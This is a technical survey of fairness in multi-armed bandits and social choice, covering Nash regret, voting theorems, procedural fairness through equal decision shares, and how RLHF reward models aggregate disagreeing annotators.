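The term "Nash regret" usually refers to a different problem, in which each round serves a different person. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of a clinical trial that treats one patient per round. Each drug has the same mean response for every patient, so the reward table has only one row and the same arm is best for everyone. The unfairness arises because the losses from exploration fall mostly on early patients.

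Ordinary regret adds up the patients' losses and ignores how they are spread. Nash regret uses the geometric mean over the T rounds:

$$\mathrm{NR}_T=\mu^*-\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E[\mu_{a_t}]\Big)^{1/T}$$

Here $\mathbb E[\mu_{a_t}]$ is patient t's expected reward before the trial starts, when nobody knows which drug the algorithm will choose for them.

Average regret and Nash regret are often close. Suppose the drugs have agent 1's means of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, and the trial gives each of the first 1,000 patients a random drug and the other 9,000 the best one. The average regret per patient is 0.030 and the Nash regret is 0.037. The measures differ much more when some patients' expected rewards are close to zero. If a UCB rule starts by trying the drugs in a fixed order and one drug has a mean of zero, some patient is certain to get that drug, and that patient's expected reward of zero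 makes the geometric mean zero for the entire trial.

Barman and colleagues avoid this by starting with random choices, which give every early patient an expected reward of at least $\mu^*/K$. Their algorithm then switches to a modified UCB rule, and its Nash regret is of order $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$. This is an average per patient, so it matches the best possible ordinary regret up to the logarithmic factor. The random phase can be long. With three drugs and 10,000 patients, the first version of the algorithm would choose randomly for about 8,000 of them. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2025) shows that the standard UCB rule also works after a random phase, and that rewards don't have to be bounded.

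The geometric mean slows learning much less here than in Zhang and colleagues' problem, even though a trial may involve thousands of people. Learning was hard in their problem when one agent's rewards were tiny and others' were large. In a trial, the best drug is equally good for everyone, so if its mean reward is close to zero, no patient loses much by getting a different drug.

Stricter forms of fairness can cost more. Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury use power means with a negative exponent, −s, so that the worst-treated patients count for more. They prove that regret per patient is at least of order

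$$\sqrt{\frac{K^{\max(1,s)}}{T}}$$

for a fixed level of noise. Up to s = 1, the harmonic mean, this is no worse than for ordinary regret. At s = 2 with ten drugs, a trial needs about ten times as many patients to reach the same regret. The proof considers trials in which only one drug works. At the start nobody knows which, so on average over these trials a patient has a one in K chance of getting it, and the negative exponent turns these low expectations into a large penalty.

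Their algorithm, UCB-HARE, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It puts the drugs in random order and tries those near the front more often, so it soon finds one that clearly has some benefit. It then pairs each risky trial of another drug with a use of this safe one. Earlier methods, which explored all drugs equally, had about $\sqrt K$ times as much regret when s is above 1.

All these results measure a patient's prospects before the trial begins, but a trial happens only once. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, therefore takes the geometric mean of the mean benefits of the drugs that patients actually receive. If any drug has a mean benefit of zero, giving it to a single patient makes the score zero, so a learner that has to try every drug can't succeed. Ghosh avoids this by assuming that every drug has at least some small positive mean benefit, which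 the algorithm doesn't need to know. Regret per patient then has the same order as before, $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$.

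## Votes and equal say when rewards cannot be compared

Adding rewards assumes that 0.8 for one agent means the same as 0.8 for another. That is reasonable if three phones measure a channel's speed in megabits per second, but less so if three people rate a treatment from 0 to 1, because one person's 0.8 may be another's 0.4.

### Units and zeros

Suppose agent 3 reports half of each of its rewards, so its row becomes 0, 0.45, 0.3. It still prefers B to C and C to A, and it would make the same choice between any two lotteries. But the totals are now 1.6 for A, 0.65 for B and 1.5 for C, so A has the highest total instead of C.

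The policy with the highest minimum changes too, to a lottery with a 46% chance of B and a 54% chance of C. Nash welfare, the product of the rewards, halves under every policy, so C still has the highest. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls this property scale independence and notes that the sum and the minimum lack it.

The product depends instead on where each agent sets its zero. If agent 3 adds 1 to each of its original rewards, every arm's total rises by 1, so C still has the highest sum. But agent 3 now appears well off under every arm, so maximizing the product protects it less. The policy with the highest product plays A 78% of the time and C 22%, which gives agent 3 a reward of 0.13 on its original scale.

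*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) sets each agent's zero at a baseline, such as what the agent has when it receives no resources, and counts only gains above it. The paper requires the group's ranking to respect unanimous preferences, change continuously, and compare any two outcomes using only the agents' rewards from those two and from the baseline. If the ranking also has to stay the same when any agent changes its units, it must follow a weighted product of the gains. The weights are equal only if we also assume that all agents count alike.

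A two-player game illustrates the problem. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, but it raises the ratio of the best total payoff to the equilibrium total from 1.5 to 1.625. The same ratio for the product of the payoffs stays at 2.25.

Someone still has to choose the baseline. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) uses the average of an agent's rewards over all options. In the three-agent table, this average is 0.5 for every agent. C is the only arm that puts every agent above this baseline, and it again has the highest product.

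Another approach is to impose a common scale on the agents, for example by rescaling each row so that the agent's worst arm scores 0 and its best scores 1. The totals are then 2.00 for A, 1.00 for B and 2.10 for C. This treats an agent that hardly cares which arm the group chooses the same as one that cares a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also raises the problem of expensive tastes, since a person who is hard to please may need far more resources to reach the top of the scale.

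### A sum with unknown weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave what is still the best-known argument for adding. His aggregation theorem concerns rankings of lotteries, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. It attaches a number to every outcome and prefers the lottery with the higher average.
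- The group's ranking has the same form.
- If every agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

The group must then rank each lottery p by a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities,

$$\sum_m w_m\,u_m(p)$$

where every weight $w_m$ is positive. This is a strong conclusion, because none of the assumptions mentions addition across agents.

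But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. An agent's choices between lotteries determine its utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero. For example, agent 1 is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 71% chance of A and a 29% chance of B, so C lies 71% of the way from B to A on agent 1's utility scale. But agent 1's choices don't show how long that scale is compared with agent 3's.

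If agents 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, C is the best arm when agent 3's weight is between 0.67 and 3.33. With a lower weight on agent 3 the best arm is A, and with a higher weight it is B. All three answers are consistent with Harsanyi's assumptions. A rule that all agents count equally would determine the best arm only if we already had a common unit for their rewards.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts this objection but rejects another from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They argued that utilities inferred from choices between lotteries might not measure well-being, so adding them might not give total well-being. Greaves replies that the word "well-being" was never precise enough to define a different numerical scale. On that view, Harsanyi gave the word a definite meaning and did not confuse two quantities.

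Maximising Nash welfare conflicts with the assumption that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility. In the earlier example, where four agents want X and six want Y, Nash welfare is zero if the group always chooses the same arm but positive under the 40/60 lottery. A group that ranks lotteries by expected utility never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results. Anyone who thinks the 40/60 lottery is fairer than always choosing Y therefore has a reason to doubt the assumption. Greaves notes that several critics have questioned it for groups.

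### Counting votes

Voting avoids the problem of units because it uses only each agent's ranking of the arms. In the three-agent table, agents 1 and 2 rank the arms A, C, B, and agent 3 ranks them B, C, A. In one-on-one votes, A beats both B and C by two votes to one. An arm that beats every other arm one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner.

The Borda count instead gives an arm points for its place in each ranking. With three arms, we can give 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for last.

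| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average reward | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Both voting rules choose A, which gives agent 3 nothing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, in connection with reward models, that the Borda count often favours broadly acceptable compromises. Here, C's three second places aren't enough for it to win. The votes would be the same if C gave agents 1 and 2 a reward of 0.79 each, almost as much as A, or 0.11 each, hardly more than B.

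Majority voting may also produce no winner at all. In this table every agent has a different ranking:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Agent 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. If the group votes on two arms and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the arm left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. The Borda count gives each arm 3 points, which leaves a three-way tie. The average rewards (0.50 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.43 for C) would separate the arms, but using them requires comparing rewards between agents.

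### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every difficulty of this kind. He asked for a rule that turns the agents' rankings into a ranking for the group and meets five conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings the agents might have.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every agent prefers one arm to another, so does the group.
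- The group's ranking of two arms depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- No agent is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

With three or more arms, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting violates the condition on cycles, and the Borda count violates the fourth condition, which Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If agent 3 in the original table moved C above B, C would gain a point and tie with A at 4, even though no agent would have changed how it ranks A against C.

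Each condition has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that little has been written in defence of independence, even though the theorem depends on it. An arm that is "irrelevant" in Arrow's sense may be a serious option. Agent 3's ranking of B relative to A and C gives some evidence of how strongly it prefers one of those two to the other, and independence forbids the group to use that evidence.

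The group can also avoid the impossibility if it knows that only certain rankings will occur. A set of rankings is single-peaked if we can put the arms in a line so that each agent likes the arms less and less moving away from its favourite in either direction. With an odd number of agents, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the winner is the favourite of the middle agent when we order the agents by their favourites along the line. The three-agent table is single-peaked if we put the arms in the order A, C, B. Two of the three agents like A most, so the middle agent's favourite is A, even though C is the middle arm.

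Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid the impossibility is to use more information than rankings. Knowing how strong each agent's preferences are isn't enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen showed that the impossibility remains if agents have numerical utilities that can't be compared across agents. A common unit is enough to rank outcomes by the sum of utilities, and comparable levels are enough to rank them by the minimum. The weighted product of Shilov and colleagues needs no comparison between agents, but it violates Arrow's independence condition because it lets the ranking of any two outcomes depend on a third, the baseline.

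### When agents can lie

Earlier, agent 1 got its favourite arm by understating its reward from C. If the group adds up the reports without limiting their size, agent 1 can also get that arm by multiplying its whole row by any number above 2. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* gives a two-agent example of such exploitation and proposes rescaling every report to a standard length before using it.

Agents can't exaggerate the size of their rewards in a ranking, but they can still misreport the order. Under the Borda count, agent 3 can pretend to prefer C to B. C then ties with A, and if the group breaks the tie at random, agent 3's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.3. In a 15-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks the leading option last and turns a 52–51 defeat for the option that voter prefers into a 52–51 victory.

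Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that many voting rules besides the Borda count can reward lying. Suppose a rule always picks exactly one arm, accepts any rankings, and can pick at least three different arms depending on the rankings. Then either one agent is a dictator, or some agent can sometimes gain by lying. Lying successfully may require knowing a lot about the others' preferences, so the theorem doesn't mean that agents will often manage it. The theorem also allows exceptions when the possible rankings are limited. For example, if everyone knows that the rankings are single-peaked along the line A, C, B, no agent can gain by misreporting in a majority vote.

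The group can also use a lottery, drawing one agent at random with equal chances and playing that agent's favourite arm. This rule is called random dictatorship. An agent's report has an effect only if the group draws that agent, and in that case its best report is its true favourite, so it doesn't need to know anything about the others.

*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) describes a result that Gibbard proved in 1977. If no agent is indifferent between any two arms, this rule, random dictatorship, is the only one that treats all agents alike, never rewards lying and never plays an arm if everyone prefers another. "Never rewards lying" is a strong requirement here, because a lie must not raise an agent's expected reward for any rewards that fit its true ranking.

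If we allow the group to play some bad arms, other rules become possible. Of these, the randomized Copeland rule most favours Condorcet winners, according to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022). The rule amounts to picking two arms at random and holding a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by lying because each vote is between only two arms. With K arms, the rule plays a Condorcet winner with probability 2/K. In the three-agent table, it plays A two thirds of the time and C one third, which gives agents 1 and 2 a reward of 0.73 each and agent 3 a reward of 0.20. But with four arms, it can play an arm up to a third of the time even when every agent prefers the same other arm.

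Random dictatorship is not fully defined when an agent has several favourite arms. The usual solution is to draw a random order of the agents and let each in turn narrow the options to the ones it likes best. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four agents in which this produces a lottery over four arms, although all four agents would prefer a coin toss between two of those arms. They prove that with at least four agents and four arms, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can treat all agents equally, treat all arms equally, avoid such lotteries and discourage lying, even if the requirement on lying is weaker than Gibbard's.

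### An equal share of the decision

Caiata and colleagues defend a rule very close to random dictatorship on different grounds. They want each agent to have an equal say, which they consider part of fairness whatever rewards result. They cite psychological research on people who cared about being heard as well as about the result. In one case, a court dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, but she left angry because the judge had never listened to her argument.

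They also give the example of two children in a car who both like the front seat best, then the back right, then the back left. If one always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, their average satisfaction may be similar, even though only one of them ever sits in the front.

An agent's decision share is the total probability that the policy puts on the agent's favourite arm or arms. A policy is procedurally fair if we can divide its probability into M equal parts, one for each of the M agents, so that each agent's part lies entirely on that agent's favourites. Equivalently, for any group of S agents, the arms that are a favourite of at least one member must have a combined probability of at least S/M.

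When every agent has a single favourite, the only policy that meets this definition is the lottery that random dictatorship produces. In the three-agent table, this lottery gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. Each agent controls a third of the policy, but agents 1 and 2 each have a decision share of 2/3 because they favour the same arm, while agent 3 has a decision share of 1/3.

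When an agent has more than one favourite arm, several policies can be fair. Suppose one agent's only favourite is X, and another likes X and Y equally. The second agent could put its half of the probability on either arm, but putting it on X gives both agents a decision share of 1. Caiata and colleagues therefore choose the policy that maximises the product of the decision shares, which they prove is always procedurally fair. This policy also lies in what they call the procedural core, meaning that no group of agents could use its combined part of the probability to give some of its members a larger decision share without giving others a smaller one.

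This choice gives up some of random dictatorship's resistance to lying. In an example with four agents, the first likes X and Y best, the second X and Z, the third only Y, and the fourth only Z. If all are honest, the policy gives Y and Z probability 1/2 each, and the first agent's decision share is 1/2. If the first agent claims to like only X, the policy gives 3/8 to X, 1/4 to Y and 3/8 to Z. The first agent's decision share, counted over its true favourites, X and Y, then rises to 5/8.

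Caiata and colleagues measure how close a policy is to being procedurally fair by giving each agent an equal share of the probability and calculating how much of it the agents can place on their favourite arms without exceeding any arm's probability under the policy. Suppose two agents prefer X, one prefers Y, and the policy plays each arm half the time. The agent who prefers Y can place its full 1/3. The two who prefer X have 2/3 between them but can place only 1/2. The score is therefore 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

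### Learning the agents' favourites

The group can't divide the decision this way until it knows which arms the agents like best. Caiata and colleagues give a learning algorithm that starts by playing every arm once. After that, each round t runs as follows:

1. For each arm k, the algorithm calculates an allowance for error, $\sqrt{2\ln(MKt)/n_k}$, where $n_k$ is the number of plays so far.
2. For each agent, it lists every arm that could still be a favourite. An arm stays on the list if its average plus c times its allowance is at least as high as the leading arm's average minus c times the leader's allowance, where c is at least 1.
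3. It finds the policy that would maximise the product of the decision shares if all the listed arms were favourites.
4. With probability $t^{-(1-\gamma)}$ it plays a random arm, and otherwise it follows the policy. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast random play dies out.

The random plays are necessary because the policy might never play an arm that is still on an agent's list, and the group would then never find out whether the arm belongs there.

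Regret here means the number of rounds in which at least one agent's list is wrong, counting each of the K opening plays as a mistake. With high probability it is at most of order

$$K+\frac{T^\gamma}{\gamma}+\left(\frac{(1+c)^2\,\gamma K\ln(MKT)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between an agent's favourite and any arm that isn't one. The middle term counts the random plays, and the last term is the time it takes to get the lists right. A larger γ means more random plays but faster learning.

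The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. In the three-agent table, $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.2. With γ = 0.7 and c = 1, the values that Caiata and colleagues use in their test, about 900 of the first 10,000 plays are random. But the constants in the proof guarantee correct lists only after nearly 7 million rounds. The regret also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. A list that wrongly includes an arm 0.001 below the favourite counts as much as one that includes an arm 0.5 below.

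### What equal say costs

Equal say can conflict with the other objectives. Caiata and colleagues prove this with examples. In one, a single agent gets a reward only from X and the others get 1 from Y. With three agents and a reward of 0.5 from X, the procedurally fair policy plays X a third of the time. Never playing X maximises the sum of the rewards, and playing it two thirds of the time makes the agents' rewards equal.

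They also show that neither procedural fairness nor Nash welfare is always better on every measure. Suppose one agent gets 0.4 from arm X and 1 from arm Y, and another gets 1 from X and 0.6 from Y. The procedurally fair policy plays each arm half the time, for a total reward of 1.5. Maximising Nash welfare means playing Y eleven times out of twelve, which raises the total to 1.58 but lowers the procedural score to 0.58. These results are much weaker than Arrow's theorem, because they show only that the objectives conflict in some reward tables.

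To see how large the conflicts usually are, they generated 7,776 reward tables with two to ten agents and two to ten arms. They scored each policy on equal say, on equality of rewards and on the share of the highest possible total that it achieved. The averages were:

| Objective of the policy | Equal say | Equality | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Smallest differences in reward | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
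| Sum | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generalized Gini (more weight on worse-off agents) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On average, optimizing for equal say reduces the total reward by only 3%, while optimizing for the other objectives reduces the equal-say score by between 13% and 33%. The other policies' equal-say scores varied a lot from table to table, and for most of these policies they fell as the agents disagreed more.

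Almost any policy scores well in the equality column, so a high score there is weak evidence that rewards are equal. The score subtracts the average squared difference between agents' rewards, and squaring makes moderate differences tiny. In the three-agent table, the equal-say lottery gives agent 3 about half as much as the others and still scores 0.95. Many of the simulated agents also had several favourites, which makes it easier to give everyone a say with little loss.

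A further test used 50 rankings of four options, collected on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Caiata and colleagues turned each voter's ranking into rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1. The procedurally fair policy scored 1.00 on equal say, 0.99 on equality and 0.90 on total reward. On the same measures, maximising the sum scored 0.38, 0.86 and 1.00, and maximising Nash welfare scored 0.76, 0.95 and 0.99. Because the rewards are almost evenly spaced, maximising the sum here is nearly the same as maximising the Borda score. Comparing total rewards also requires assuming that every voter's first choice is worth the same amount, which rankings can't show.

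### A compromise that everyone prefers

The three-agent table is a harder case for equal say than the averages suggest:

| Policy | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | Equal-say score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C always | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A with probability 2/3, B with 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1 |
| A always | 0.80 | 0 | 0.67 |

The equal-say lottery guarantees each agent at least a third of the most it could get, and agent 3 gets exactly a third. All three agents would be better off with C, and showing this only requires comparing each agent's own reward under the two policies, not rewards between agents. But C has the lowest possible equal-say score, lower than that of always playing A, which gives agent 3 nothing.

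Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out. Random dictatorship never chooses an arm if everyone prefers another arm, but C is better only than a lottery over A and B, not than either arm alone. The rankings don't show whether C is better than the lottery. If C gave agents 1 and 2 a reward of only 0.2, their rankings would be the same, but they would prefer the lottery.

Caiata and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that representation is valuable in its own right, so a good second choice can make up for lost reward but not for lost influence. On their view, taking equal influence seriously means accepting a lower reward, and a group that prefers a compromise is giving up representation for a better result.

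The reply is most convincing when an agent never gets its way while others often do, as with the children in the car, and less convincing when nobody gets a first choice and everyone prefers the result. Under the definition, agents can put their part of the decision only on their favourites, so they can't use it to support C even if they all want to. The budget procedure that Kroer and Peters analyse arguably gives agents an equal say as well, but it lets them spread their equal parts over any arms, and these three end up at C.

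Equal say can also make one agent much worse off while barely helping the other. In another example from Caiata and colleagues, one agent gets 1 from X and 0.99 from Y, while the other gets nothing from X and 1 from Y. Nash welfare is highest if the group always plays Y. Equal say requires the group to play X half the time, so the first agent gains 0.005 and the second loses 0.5. Some people might accept that loss for the sake of a fair process, but the psychological evidence is about people and gives little reason to accept the same loss for three phones that need a channel.

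Equal say has the advantage of needing little information. To discover that C is better for everyone, the group has to ask agents about more than their favourites, and agents can then gain by lying. For example, if the group maximises Nash welfare and agent 1 reports 0.3 for C instead of 0.6, the policy changes from C alone to a lottery with a 30% chance of A. Agent 1's reward rises from 0.60 to 0.66, and agent 3's falls to 0.42.

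## Reward models trained on people who disagree

Chatbot developers face the same kind of disagreement when they train one model on the judgements of many people. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good, so the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with annotators choosing between two outputs for the same prompt. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that gives every possible output a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs. Here the annotators are the agents and the outputs are the arms.

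### Fitting one score to many judgements

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which output x beats output y with probability

$$\sigma(r(x)-r(y)),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where r is the score. A lead of 1 point means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, by minimising

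$$-\sum_{x\ne y}P(x\succ y)\,\ln\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$$

where $P(x\succ y)$ is the share of their comparisons that x wins against y. Each output has only one score, so the method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the scores mean when annotators really do differ. If the developer has unlimited data, compares all pairs equally often and can give each output any score, the scores rank the outputs by Borda score, which here is an output's average win rate. To see why, set the derivative of the loss with respect to r(x) to zero:

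$$\sum_y\sigma(r(x)-r(y))=\sum_y P(x\succ y)$$

Both sums count the comparison of x with itself as one half. The right side is x's total win rate. The left side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every output, so an output with a higher total win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

Suppose the three agents in the reward table are the annotators, and each picks x over y with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where u is its own reward. The number β is the annotators' sensitivity (it has nothing to do with the earlier weight β). Adding up each arm's win rates against the other two gives:

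| Sensitivity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 1.09 |

At sensitivity 1, the reward model ranks C first, in line with the average rewards. At sensitivity 10, it ranks A first, although A gives agent 3 nothing. The top choice changes at a sensitivity of about 5.5.

At sensitivity 10, A's fitted score is 0.23 higher than C's, and C's is 0.61 higher than B's. These scores reproduce each arm's total wins but not the win rate between each pair. For example, A beats C in 59% of comparisons, while the scores imply 56%.

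Training can make a chatbot produce one output almost every time, even if that output scores only slightly higher than the others. Under the standard objective, training multiplies the original chatbot's probability of each output by $e^{\kappa r}$ and rescales, where κ sets how strongly the developer favours high scores. If the original chatbot produced A, B and C equally often, κ = 20 would raise A's share to 99%.

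### Why decisive choices hide strong preferences

For small β, $\sigma(\beta d)$ is close to the straight line $\frac12+\beta d/4$, so if one annotator cares three times as much as another, their choice probability is about three times as far from one half. Averaging such choices is therefore nearly the same as averaging rewards. At β = 1, agent 3 prefers C to A and chooses it with a probability 0.146 above one half. Agents 1 and 2 prefer A, but their probabilities of choosing C are each only 0.050 below one half, so C wins.

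At sensitivity 10, the shifts are 0.498 and 0.381. Agent 3 still cares three times as much, but it already chooses C almost every time, so it has little room to choose it more often. The result is close to an ordinary vote, which agent 3 loses by two to one. Noisier choices contain more information about how strongly agents prefer an option, but extracting it takes a lot of data. At sensitivity 1, C beats A only 51.5% of the time, and a developer would need more than 4,000 comparisons of that pair before the lead exceeded two standard errors.

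Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few badly need the grant. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grants out, even if including them would do more good on average.

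Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators always choose the output they prefer, no method that sees only anonymous single comparisons can always rank outputs correctly by average reward. They also describe a case where the standard method does rank them correctly, in which each annotator's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every output. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because people differ much more about the grant than about other advice.

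### How much welfare can be lost

The usual measure of the damage is distortion, the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for annotators with Bradley–Terry choices and rewards between 0 and 1. If each annotator makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

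$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many outputs. For RLHF without any limit on how far training can change the chatbot, the distortion is at most $D^2$, and for large β it can be at least about β.

| Sensitivity | Lowest possible guarantee, D | Upper bound for RLHF, D² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The three-agent example is far from the worst case. At sensitivity 10, choosing A instead of C gives a ratio of only 0.60/0.53, or 1.125.

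The lower bound comes from a population whose comparisons contain no information. Suppose 4.8% of annotators get a reward of 1 from one special output and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special output and 0.01 from each of the others. At sensitivity 10, every output then wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special output has five times the average reward of the rest, but a developer can only find it by guessing.

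In practice, developers limit how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour. With such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. For example, suppose β is 10 and there are three outputs, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone gets a reward of 0.1 from X, 0 from Y and 1 from Z, but two people in 10,000 get 1 from Y and 0 from the others. Z wins almost every comparison, but because of those two people, Y beats Z slightly more often than X does (2.5 times in 10,000 against 2.2). If Z appears in the comparisons at least 25,000 times as often as X or Y, the reward model scores Y above X. If the original chatbot also hardly ever produces Z, the limit stops training from making Z common, so training moves the chatbot to Y, whose average reward is one five-hundredth of X's.

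This requires a huge mismatch between the outputs people compare and those the chatbot produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of at most D, with or without a limit on training. The developer estimates how often each output beats each other output, instead of giving each one a single score, and then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other permitted policy. Those other policies include the one with the highest average reward, and a policy that wins at least half the time against that one can't have too much lower an average reward.

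Nash learning has a better guarantee than ordinary RLHF, but it sometimes makes a worse choice. In the three-agent example, it switches from C to A once a majority of choices favour A, at a sensitivity of about 4.8. Between 4.8 and 5.5, it picks A while ordinary RLHF still picks C.

### When outputs share features

A real reward model can't score each output independently, because it has to score outputs that nobody has compared. It calculates scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one output changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the fitted model can rank one output below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

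A small example shows how. Four outputs differ in how detailed and how accurate they are:

| Output | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1.01 |

Every annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.5. For detail, 60% of annotators have a weight of 1 and 40% have a weight of −1. Everyone therefore prefers S to P, and the other five comparisons all split 60 to 40. If every annotator compares every pair and always picks the output they prefer, the Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.11 and accuracy a weight of about −0.19.

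The weight is negative because Q beats P by the same margin as R beats Q, so the two leads in score should be similar. But R has two more units of detail than Q, and Q has only one more than P. The fit makes up the difference by rewarding Q for being less accurate than P. The unanimous comparison barely counters this, since S and P are only 0.01 apart. Ranking S below P does little harm in itself, but training a chatbot on these scores would push it to be less accurate in everything it wrote.

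In this example, the fit also fails a second condition that Ge and colleagues consider. A majority prefers R to Q, Q to S and S to P, and a weighted sum of features could produce that ranking, but the fit produces a different one. Both failures can occur with any strictly convex loss and with the other commonly used convex losses. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy shows that the failure on unanimous preferences can also occur in richer models.

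Other ways of fitting the scores can avoid both problems. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that ranks outputs by how many others they beat in majority comparisons, as far as the features allow, and never overrides a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead proposes removing some of the non-unanimous majority preferences to break any cycles, then using linear programming to find scores that fit the rest.

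### Cycles among outputs

Even scores chosen freely for each output can't match every majority preference if those preferences form a Condorcet cycle. If three annotators rank three outputs at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Adding annotators never raises it much above 9%. But Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with at least three annotators, the chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows.

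In their model, some outputs can be more popular than others, but only within fixed limits, so no output can be far more popular than all the rest as the number of outputs grows. A cycle may also involve only outputs that nobody would want. The final choice depends more on whether some output beats all the others. With three annotators, the chance of this is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs, so going from 100 outputs to 10,000 reduces it to about a tenth.

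Liu, Long and colleagues think Nash learning could help here. When no output beats all the others, its policy is a lottery over several of them, known in voting theory as a maximal lottery. In the earlier table with cyclic majority preferences, the lottery gives A, B and C equal chances if annotators always pick their favourite. Ordinary RLHF tends to settle on one output if the developer optimises hard enough. But the lottery protects a minority only when majority preferences are cyclic. In the main three-agent table at sensitivity 10, A beats both other arms, so Nash learning plays A every time.

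Near-duplicates can also change which output ranks first. In the circular table, all three arms have the same Borda score. If the comparisons include C in two slightly different wordings, B ranks first because it beats both versions. Two wordings of A would put C first. This is a practical problem because language models produce many variants of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbors, but somebody still has to decide when two outputs count as close.

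Coarse features in a reward model may hide a preference cycle entirely. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss, relative to a perfect prediction of annotators' choices, into two parts. The first comes from information lost when the features make different outputs look alike. The second comes from forcing the preferences that the features do capture into a single ranking. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second.

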